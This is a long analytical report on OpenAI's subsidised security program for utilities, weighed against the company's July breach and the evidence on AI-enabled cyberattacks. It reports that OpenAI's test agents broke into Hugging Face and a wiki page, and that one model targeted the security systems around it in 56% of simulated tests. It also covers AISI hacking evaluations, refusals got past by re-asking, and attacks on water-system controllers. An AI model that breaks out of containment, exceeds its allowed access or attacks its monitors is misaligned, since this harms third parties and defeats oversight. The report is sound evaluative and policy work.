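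According to Fortune, evidence emerged late in the week of the pledge that a different group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, which the company had not disclosed. The takeover may have done less damage than the July breach, but the failure to disclose it is harder to excuse because OpenAI had just signed an open letter calling for AI companies to share more information about threats.

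### What the breach means for a utility

A company can fail to control its own tests and still sell a useful product. Hugging Face had strong reason to refuse OpenAI's help, but it joined the company's trusted access program. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defenses. He also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. However, Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, so it could judge the tools and their risks much better than a village water system could.

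The breach matters to a utility that uses Daybreak because the utility may give OpenAI firewall settings, old control scripts or a map of its network, which would be useful to an attacker. OpenAI's agents got further into OpenAI's internal systems than anyone there had intended, and a skilled outsider might find a way in too. The utility therefore has good reason to arrange for OpenAI to retain none of its data.

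The other reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, is also one of the main models available through Blue. The other, a research model, did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since restricted access to it. But OpenAI later tested Sol on the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, in a simulation with bait placed around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

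OpenAI stresses that these figures describe test conditions, not normal use. It also believes that the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the breach. That is only partly reassuring for a Blue customer, because Blue removes some of the screening that other customers get. OpenAI's advice to keep security work away from live equipment is therefore important. A model that reviews copies of files on an isolated computer has little chance to do harm, even if it misbehaves.

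### Resignations and investigations

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted them to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

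Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which quotes the essay by way of TechCrunch, also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch did not report any link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

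Robinson knew the release process from the inside, so his opinion carries weight. But he is criticizing how OpenAI develops and launches models, and someone could agree with him entirely and still advise a town to take the free credits.

In August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. In October, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail about their agents' break-ins and asked whether any had affected organizations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic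 replies as probes loom*).

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An investigation would not prove that OpenAI broke the law, and a utility could not judge from a fine whether Daybreak works.

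Other AI companies have this problem too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during testing, and Meta has reported a similar incident. These disclosures make it harder to argue that OpenAI is unusually careless, but easier to argue that AI companies in general are building models they can't yet contain.

### The August slowdown

OpenAI's main answer to criticism of its conduct is that it slowed down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

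OpenAI had also made its monitoring much stricter. The system now alerts staff at once if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

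But the slowdown was narrow and short. Most research, deployment and product work continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and outside researchers doubted that one company could change much while its competitors kept going. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, six days before the pledge.

Just over a week before the August announcement, TechSpot noted, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against AI companies that failed to slow down. His threat can't fully explain OpenAI's response, because the company had begun halting some internal work immediately after the breach. The new rules are better evidence of changed conduct than the pause, because OpenAI intends to keep them.

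### Who gains from the program

The Next Web argued that the planned share sales give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to show that their powerful models come with visible protections. A program that helps small towns defend their water systems could reassure investors as well as regulators, and it introduces OpenAI's products to thousands of organizations that might later pay for them.

The Next Web also wrote that the subsidy "installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking". That overstates what most recipients will do if they follow OpenAI's advice to give the models copies of files instead of control of the pumps. Their work can still become dependent on OpenAI.

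How much a town comes to depend on OpenAI varies with the task. If it uses its credits in January to find and correct a dangerous firewall rule, the corrected rule will still work in April, after the credits have gone. Another town might use its credits to have a model read its security logs every night. When the credits run out, it will have to pay OpenAI, switch to another supplier or go back to leaving the logs unread. By then, its staff will have learned OpenAI's tools and built their routines around them, so switching will take time they may not have.

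If many utilities relied on OpenAI for monitoring, an outage, a price rise or a security breach at the company could affect them all at once. OpenAI can also cut off a customer, as it did to some individual users in August.

Alternatives to OpenAI's tools limit this danger. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the July intrusion, and Brockman wrote in his August essay that competitors sold suitable tools. A utility could reduce its dependence by keeping its inventory, findings and repair notes in ordinary files that a person or another model could use. OpenAI could help by telling recipients now what they would pay after the subsidy ends.

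Williams sees a conflict of interest in the open letter of 27 August. Commenting on the letter, not the pledge, he told CPO Magazine that the AI companies behind it had suffered "major containment failures of their own agents". He thought they were replacing "we screwed up" with the message that "AI powered compromises are inevitable", which he does not believe. He accepts that AI is changing security and described the warnings as a mix of real threat and hype.

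OpenAI's account of the July breach partly supports him. OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have stopped the breach. If that's true, the breach was avoidable, and OpenAI can't use it as proof that such break-ins have to happen. But the breach did show what a capable model can do when those safeguards are off, as they would be on an attacker's private copy. So OpenAI can be responsible for the breach and still be right to warn others.

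Williams is less fair to the letter's overall message. Its signatories argued that defenders could use AI to fix old weaknesses before attackers reached them, which would make no sense if compromise were inevitable. At the September summit, Brockman came closer to fatalism when he relayed security chiefs' fears about outages, but he was introducing a program meant to prevent them.

McFarlane, another critic of the letter, had wanted the signatories to put "substantial skin in the game". OpenAI's pledge partly meets that demand, though its cost to the company depends on the undisclosed discount.

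A firewall rule that protects a pumping station works equally well whether OpenAI paid for it out of generosity or to win a customer. The motive matters more in decisions that OpenAI still controls, such as whether recipients can spend credits with other firms and how the company measures success. The Next Web suggested judging the program after six months by whether the number of organizations approved for Daybreak had grown from 2,000 to 20,000. That growth would help OpenAI's sales even if none of the new organizations had fixed any flaws. Counting repaired flaws would be harder but more useful to the public.

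### How the press and politicians reacted

News reports on 3 September generally treated the pledge as useful help from a company in trouble. Cybersecurity Dive quoted supporters in local government and health care, then described OpenAI as facing "heightened scrutiny". The Register's report, as carried by Autobound, referred to "all of this civic-minded work" before turning to Astra. Axios wrote mostly about the program and the threat, and ended with a "reality check" about long-standing problems that more services and training wouldn't solve.

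Most of these articles described what OpenAI would provide. There were no results to report on the day of the announcement, so the company's recent behavior was the best evidence readers had about whether to trust it.

Lawmakers and officials focused on the breach and the pace of AI development. Sanders, the state attorneys general and the European Commission all acted on those subjects, but none of their actions targeted Daybreak. The clearest sign from Congress on subsidized defense came from Naz Durakoğlu, the Senate aide who saw broad bipartisan agreement on using defensive AI in infrastructure.

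After the break-ins, more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition calling on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. This would address the eWeek researchers' doubt about one company acting alone. If the slowdown included developers of open-weight models, it would also give small utilities more time to use whatever help they receive. OpenAI's pledge did not call for a coordinated slowdown.

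## Whether AI-enabled attacks are about to become far more common

In the August open letter on OpenAI's website, the signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months". They gave no figures, starting point or date. By early December 2026, a little over three months later, AI models had become much better at breaking into networks in tests, and Britain's cyber agency had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. But the agency gave no number, and no public count showed whether attacks overall had also risen.

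### Making the forecast testable

"More widespread" most plainly means a larger number of attacks, but a utility also has reason to worry if attackers move faster, need less skill or do more damage. Each of these can change without the others. If a criminal group that used to write its own break-in scripts starts asking a model to write them, the number of AI-enabled attacks goes up, but the group has no more victims than before. Small towns are in much more danger if the same model allows fifty new groups to start.

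Testing the forecast also requires a date. One option is the end of February 2027, six months after the letter and about when OpenAI wants recipients to have used their credits. A fair test would be whether AI-enabled attacks at least double by then, and whether total attacks also grow much faster than before. OpenAI has not proposed this test, and a reader could reasonably choose different thresholds.

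Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which does not sell AI models, has made similar forecasts. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The agency gave a longer period for critical infrastructure, the focus of OpenAI's program, where it expects AI-powered attacks within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

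Forecasts like these are hard to check afterwards. In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The security company CrowdStrike counted 27% more intrusions in the year to June 2025. But the NCSC didn't say how large an increase it expected, and CrowdStrike's total doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI.

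### What models can do in tests

The best evidence on capability comes from government testers, who can give each new model the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short hacking tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

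In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not say exactly by how much, because both models succeeded almost every time at its longest tasks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

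A real attack also requires planning and persistence, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the goal, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A later version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network was weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had planted the route.

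AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route through it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which many Blue users rely on, never solved it. In under eight months, the best models went from finishing a weakly defended network to finding their own way through a hardened one. The NCSC, which had advised AISI on its harder ranges, described the change in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC also urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

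*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports a similar jump from Sol to Astra on challenges that use real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with Sol's 14%, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with Sol's 17%. Astra did worse on the medium challenges (30%) than on the hard ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

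On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They saw no immediate threat to the public.

All these results are about capability. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so an ordinary customer could not get the same help. A model can also fail a test any number of times without risk, while a criminal has to choose a victim, avoid arrest and find a way to profit. AISI wrote in May that its measurements don't show how these skills will translate to defended, real-world systems.

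The summer's accidents provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. AI largely carried out these break-ins, but no attacker had ordered them, so they provide little evidence of how often criminals will use AI in the same way.

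### How soon anyone could run such a model

OpenAI's forecast depends heavily on open-weight models. In July, AISI tested the best one available, GLM-5.2 from China. On short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

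The safeguards did little to stop the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. The attacks were also fairly cheap. One full run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

Other measurements are less alarming. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's comparison for the research organization Epoch AI, ranks the newer GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model and puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Brockman expected GLM-5.3 to come out at the end of August and speed up the threat significantly. If it came out then, its cyber skills roughly matched those of the best closed models in February, before the jump AISI saw with Mythos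 Preview and GPT-5.5. In the spring, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but it was measuring general ability as well as hacking. Brockman's estimate of "only a few months" is therefore reasonably accurate. The claim that the gap is still shrinking rests mainly on AISI's comparison with 2025.

A single lag also hides large differences between skills. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

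| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full control gained through flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (41 tasks) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, only about three months after the first closed model did. An attacker who can try ten times, or target ten victims, could make use of that success rate. But the testers had already given the model access to the network, and it could not do the harder work of turning browser flaws into complete exploits. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

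GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. If open-weight models also trail it by four to seven months, they will match it between early January and early April 2027. By then, the letter's six months would be partly or entirely over. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat this spring's large jumps.

Some attackers don't have to wait, because they steal access to closed models. In May, CrowdStrike investigated an intruder who had taken over a company's cloud account and used it to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. The requests varied so much that CrowdStrike thought most came from the intruder's own customers. The NCSC also lists illegal resellers of model access among attackers' sources. A closed model's safeguards still apply when a thief uses it, but the AI company's identity checks cover the account holder instead of the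 thief.

### The AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The clearest official evidence of attackers using AI against OpenAI's intended recipients came on 19 August, eight days before the letter. NSA (2026) announced a joint warning with other US agencies about Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) calls the danger "an active threat" and names water, energy, chemicals, food and critical manufacturing among the most targeted sectors.

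The attackers search public scanning services, which list devices reachable from the internet, for controllers with outdated software, default passwords or almost no login protection. They then use AI to help write a Python script with snap7, a free library for communicating with Siemens controllers. The script can read and change a controller's memory, its settings and the program that runs the equipment. The attackers disguise it as an ordinary monitoring tool. If it doesn't work on one model of controller, they use AI to revise it quickly.

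No step in this sequence requires a new flaw. The library and the information about the controllers' weaknesses were already public, so a skilled engineer could have written the script without AI. But the agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". Axios noted in its report on the letter that hackers previously had to spend a long time learning how industrial systems work. This is good evidence for the part of the forecast about skill, and it comes from agencies that have no AI product to sell.

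The agencies' warning is weaker evidence about how common such attacks are. The agencies don't say how many controllers the attackers reached, how many groups took part or how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing tools to prepare for later disruption. They warn that such disruption could have effects including equipment damage and safety accidents, but they report no such effects from this activity.

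### What CrowdStrike's figures measure

Most of the figures cited in the debate come from CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers the 12 months to 30 June 2026 and draws on activity that the company's analysts saw on customers' systems. Intrusions rose by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before. On its face, this slower growth is evidence against the view that AI was already multiplying attacks.

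The two percentages measure different things because CrowdStrike changed what it counts. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), earlier editions counted only "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions, in which a person controls the attack inside the victim's network. The new edition also counts automated attacks. CrowdStrike's explanation of the change doesn't make clear whether it recounted the previous year in the same way.

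The difference could be large. In a hypothetical case, the old method gives 127 intrusions in the earlier year and the new method gives 132 in the later one, an increase of about 4%. If 10 of the 132 were automated and the earlier total excluded such attacks, hands-on intrusions fell from 127 to 122. If CrowdStrike did recount the earlier year, the broader category grew by about 4%. Either way, widening the count did not reveal a surge.

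CrowdStrike calls the plateau "expected" and says it doesn't mean the danger has fallen. In its view, attackers are shifting effort from crude, high-volume campaigns to complex ones. That may be right, but the company sells protection and would presumably have treated a large increase as a sign of danger too.

The total is also weak evidence about the utilities in OpenAI's program. The ten sectors with the most intrusions include financial services and government but not water or electricity. CrowdStrike can see attacks only where its software is installed, and a water system with one IT employee may not have it.

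The report's other well-known figure is about speed. Researchers who find a flaw sometimes publish a proof of concept, which is working code that shows how to exploit it. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw of flaws with a public proof of concept happened within 48 hours of the code's release.

This figure is a share of the exploitation that happened, not of the published code. If researchers publish code for 50 flaws and attackers use only five of them, the figure measures only how quickly attackers used those five. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reported that attackers had used 88% of newly public exploits within 48 hours, which would be a much more frightening result.

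CrowdStrike (2026) doesn't attribute this speed to AI either. It says the pattern predates frontier models, though it expects them to shorten the time further. In December 2025, for example, attackers began using a serious flaw in the React website toolkit within a day of its disclosure, and CrowdStrike investigated suspected attacks at more than 80 victims in the first four days. A utility that takes a month to arrange a maintenance window would already be too slow to patch before such attacks began.

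Raw counts of exploit use can also overstate the number of attacks. In April, a researcher released exploit code for a Linux flaw called CopyFail, and CrowdStrike soon detected its use on many systems. About 94% of that activity in the first 24 hours was testing, which analysts had to sort through to find one real intruder, a group linked to Belarus, at a Ukrainian government body. If AI encourages more defenders to test their own systems, such counts could rise sharply without any increase in attacks.

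In February, CrowdStrike (2026) also reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89% in 2025. This figure counts activity by groups that use AI, however much AI contributed to each attack. The 89% and the 4% cover overlapping periods, and they can both be true if many groups adopted AI for attacks they would have made anyway. CrowdStrike says attackers most often use AI to write commands and scripts, and that what they do once inside a network is "largely unchanged", which fits this explanation.

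CrowdStrike's count ended on 30 June, two months before the letter and before the release of Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The 4% is therefore evidence that AI had not caused a flood of attacks by midsummer, but it can't refute a forecast about the autumn and winter.

### What changed from September to December

In one of the first reports after the letter, Martin wrote on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, when Horne gave his warning, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in proportion to the number of flaws found.

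By 24 November, the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model carry out an attack by choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to try next. Developers had built them for red teaming, the authorized testing of an organization's defenses.

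The most prominent framework is Artex. It was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five others and expects particular tools to come and go. It found that, compared with people working alone, the frameworks are faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run at scale. Attackers pair them with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access.

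These are the best public reports so far of hostile attacks in which AI does much of the work, and they match the direction and timing the letter predicted. They are also consistent with the tests, in which Kimi K3 could get through a weak network but couldn't build a complete browser exploit. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and thought good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The number of attacks has therefore risen sooner than their sophistication, although the letter predicted that both would rise.

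The apparent conflict between the November reports has several possible explanations. AI-assisted attacks could have doubled or tripled from a small base without changing the total much. The earlier articles also compared attacks with a surge in the discovery of flaws so large that even a real increase in attacks might have seemed small. And victims often take weeks to discover and report an intrusion, so the agency would have known more about September's attacks in late November than it did in September.

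How easily attacks are detected may also have affected the result. The NCSC says the frameworks are "noisy", meaning they make so many attempts that defenders easily notice them. The agency is therefore less likely to have missed many such attacks so far. Future frameworks might be stealthier, and the agency could then count fewer attacks even if the danger had grown.

Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects the increase to continue because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Attackers can use a framework to try a hundred things and accept that most will fail, but defenders who let a model change a live system can't accept even a few failures. Automated defenses therefore aren't mature enough to rely on. His argument supports OpenAI's urgency but gives less reason to hope that AI will soon favor defenders.

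### What would confirm or refute the forecast

The evidence would be much stronger if an agency or security company published the same measures, calculated the same way, before and after the letter. The table applies the suggested six-month test to the number of attacks and their speed, skill and damage.

| Measure | Result by the end of February 2027 that would support the forecast | Result that would count against it | Position in early December 2026 |
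|---|---|---|---|
| Number | AI-enabled attacks at least double, and total attacks grow much faster than before | More attackers use AI, but total attacks stay near their earlier trend | The NCSC reports a "marked rise" without a count |
| Speed | Attackers exploit new flaws clearly sooner than in early 2026 | The time to exploitation stays about the same | 88% within 48 hours from January to June |
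| Skill | Groups with no industrial experience start disrupting PLCs | Only experienced or state-backed groups do so | US agencies report AI-written scripts, so far for reconnaissance and testing |
| Damage | Attacks interrupt essential services more often or for longer | Attempts increase but interruptions do not | Neither the NCSC's warning nor the Siemens advisory gives a total |

Damage is the hardest of these to interpret, because attacks could double while outages stay rare if utilities use the time to close their worst gaps. In that case, the program would have succeeded. Investigators therefore need to count failed attacks as well as successful ones.

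They also have to separate AI from other causes. Hostile states carried out 200 cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. That gives a baseline of about 40 a month, but the figure isn't broken down by whether the attackers used AI. A jump to 80 a month might reflect a war or a diplomatic crisis. A rise in attacks on American water systems might likewise reflect the United States' conflict with Iran. Investigators would need to record what the AI did in each case and whether the attackers could have managed without it.

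CrowdStrike's next yearly threat report may help show whether AI-enabled attacks are becoming more common. The last one came out in February and covered the previous calendar year, so if the next follows the same schedule, it would cover the first four months after the letter. CISA's planned reporting rule could eventually provide a broader count for the United States if its forms included a question about AI. But APPA wants an exemption for the smallest power utilities, which would leave out some of the organizations OpenAI most wants to reach.

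## Whether AI tools would have helped in the July 2026 attacks on water systems

The attacks on American water systems in late July 2026 are a practical test of OpenAI's program because they hit the kind of organization it is meant for, about five weeks before the announcement. A model could have helped some of these utilities prepare, and afterwards check their equipment for tampering. But the attackers mostly used controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. To stop them, someone had to know a controller was exposed and disconnect it.

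### What the attackers did

The first public reports came from Minnesota, where attackers hit more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In Braham, they shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant. *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting hackers targeted water systems* (Casey, 2026) reported that Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, did not restore communications with its water equipment until that Tuesday afternoon. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency.

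Other states soon reported attacks. A pump station failed overnight in Clayton County, Georgia, and the water authority told residents to boil their water until tests showed it was safe. Michigan counted nine affected systems. New Jersey confirmed two incidents, in which staff switched to manual operation and customers did not lose water. By 20 August, the attacks had reached at least 12 states. Rob Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he also knew of victims outside the water sector and couldn't recall so many targets "at once with operational impact".

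The FBI and EPA described the method on 30 July in the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers connected remotely to two models of PLC, Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed the PLC's IP address, the number other computers use to reach it, so the operators' screens kept trying to connect to the old address and failed. They also turned on password protection and set their own password, which locked the utility out of the controller.

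The effect depended on what the PLC did. If it only reported a tank level, operators lost a reading, but if it ran a pump, they could lose the pump too. Victims reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI. At least one also found that someone had altered the programs on its PLCs at several sites.

### How serious the attacks were

In late August, CISA gave the first national figure, reporting "malicious cyber activity targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" during July, as quoted by CPO Magazine. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). But on 30 July CISA (2026) had reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and Cybersecurity Dive described temporary disruptions at many of the affected utilities.

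These accounts differ mainly over what counts as significant. Officials reported no contaminated drinking water, and the shutoffs they described in detail lasted hours. But Braham got through its shutoff without trouble partly because it had water in its tower.

The figure of 100 counts systems that attackers targeted, which may be more than they disrupted. One utility can own several exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be lower than the figure in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. The count also covers all of July, including the weeks before the Minnesota attacks. Minnesota's IT agency gave a similar warning about its own count, in which a system was "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water.

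### Controllers that anyone could reach

Most of the targets CISA saw were PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. A water utility may have tanks and pump stations miles from its office, and a modem lets staff check them without driving there. If the modem has a public internet address and passes every connection straight to the PLC, a stranger can reach the PLC as easily as the staff can. Many of the PLCs had no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). McLaughlin reported that the attackers also targeted devices whose owners had never changed the default username and password, which are often available online.

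Some utilities didn't know they had a problem. CISA warned that operators, vendors or the contractors who install control systems may have added modems without recording them, and that routine scans may miss them. It told even utilities with mature security to check for them. The FBI said outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who got into one customer's equipment could try the same method on the others.

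The attacks did not require a new software flaw. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from seven agencies published in April and updated on 22 July, describes "opportunistic targeting" and no new vulnerability. Cybersecurity Dive mentioned an older Rockwell flaw that can let an attacker bypass a login, but that flaw affects a different line of controllers from the MicroLogix models the FBI named.

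Neither the FBI nor CISA mentioned AI in its alert of 30 July, although federal agencies warned three weeks later about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers. One of the main strengths of Daybreak's specialized models is finding unknown flaws, which would have done little to protect a controller that was already open to the internet.

### Suspicion of Iran

US officials had been warning about Iran for months. In the joint advisory, the agencies assessed that an Iran-affiliated group had been disrupting American PLCs since at least March, probably in response to the war with the United States and Israel. That assessment covers earlier attacks. The FBI and EPA attributed the wave that began in late July only to "malicious cyber actors", and an FBI spokesperson declined to tell the Associated Press whom the bureau suspected.

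Many others did suspect Iran. An unnamed cybersecurity expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treated the attacks as Iranian and "months in the making". President Trump instead blamed Minnesota's state government, without evidence.

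In August, a group called APT Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attacks and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Hackers have reason to exaggerate, and this group also claimed access to power grids and telephone networks. The claimed partnership is also odd, because the joint advisory lists "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers. Minnesota officials called the attacks coordinated but weren't sure that one group had carried out all of them.

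Authorities had not attributed the attacks when CPO Magazine reported CISA's count, and no formal attribution seems to have followed. Knowing who was responsible would change little for a utility deciding what to fix, because anyone who found the same exposed controllers could have carried out the same attacks.

### What officials told utilities to do

The official advice mostly covers settings, connections and preparation. The table lists the main remedies and their likely effect on attacks like those in July.

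| Official remedy | Likely effect in July |
|---|---|
| Take PLCs off the public internet and send any remote access through a gateway or an encrypted connection | Closes the attackers' main route |
| Allow connections only from known computers | Blocks strangers even if the modem stays |
| Replace default passwords with strong ones | Makes it harder to log in and change settings |
| Turn the PLC's key switch to "run" | Blocks remote changes to its program and configuration |
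| Compare the PLC's program with a copy known to be good | Reveals tampering after the event |
| Keep clean backups and practice manual operation | Shortens the outage |
| Replace equipment the manufacturer no longer supports | Makes future security patches possible, but takes money and time |

The April version of the joint advisory, published 110 days before the attacks in Minnesota began, already included the first remedy, so a utility that started then had time to disconnect its controllers. The updated version came out only four days before the attacks, which left almost no time for a utility that had waited for it.

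An AI model could have helped operators understand the updated advisory, which is 15 pages long and full of port numbers and product names. An operator with no security training could have given it to a model, along with a list of the utility's equipment, and asked what to do first. But that would have helped only an operator who had seen the advisory, and only with the equipment on the list.

### Finding exposed controllers and disconnecting them

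CISA scans organizations' internet addresses for free, and on 21 August it published a guide to finding exposed devices. Scans miss some cellular modems, possibly because an organization normally tells the scanning service which addresses to check, and a modem usually gets its address from the phone company.

An AI model could help a utility find a modem its staff don't know about. For example, it might read two years of phone bills and contractors' invoices and find that the utility pays for seven cellular data lines, while the staff know of only six modems. A careful clerk could find the same mismatch, and someone would still have to search the pump stations for a seventh modem.

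In Cybersecurity Dive, Harry Thomas, co-founder of the OT security company Frenos, advised utilities to map every path into the control system and look for places where one modem or stolen password would bypass several defenses. AI analysis suits this work if the utility has a complete list of its connections, but in July the danger often came from connections missing from such lists.

Once the staff have found the modem, they can unplug it in a minute. That would have stopped the attackers, but the utility would also have lost its remote view of the station, so an operator would have had to visit more often. To keep remote access, the utility has to buy a gateway, which OpenAI's credits can't pay for, or pay the phone company for a private connection. A model can draft the gateway's settings and explain them to someone who has never configured one, which might save part of a contractor's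 fee.

The utility also has to deal with its contractor. The agencies noted that some contractors rely on an internet connection to maintain the equipment and may not know about the attacks. The utility can tell its contractor by phone, without an AI tool.

### Passwords, switches and logs

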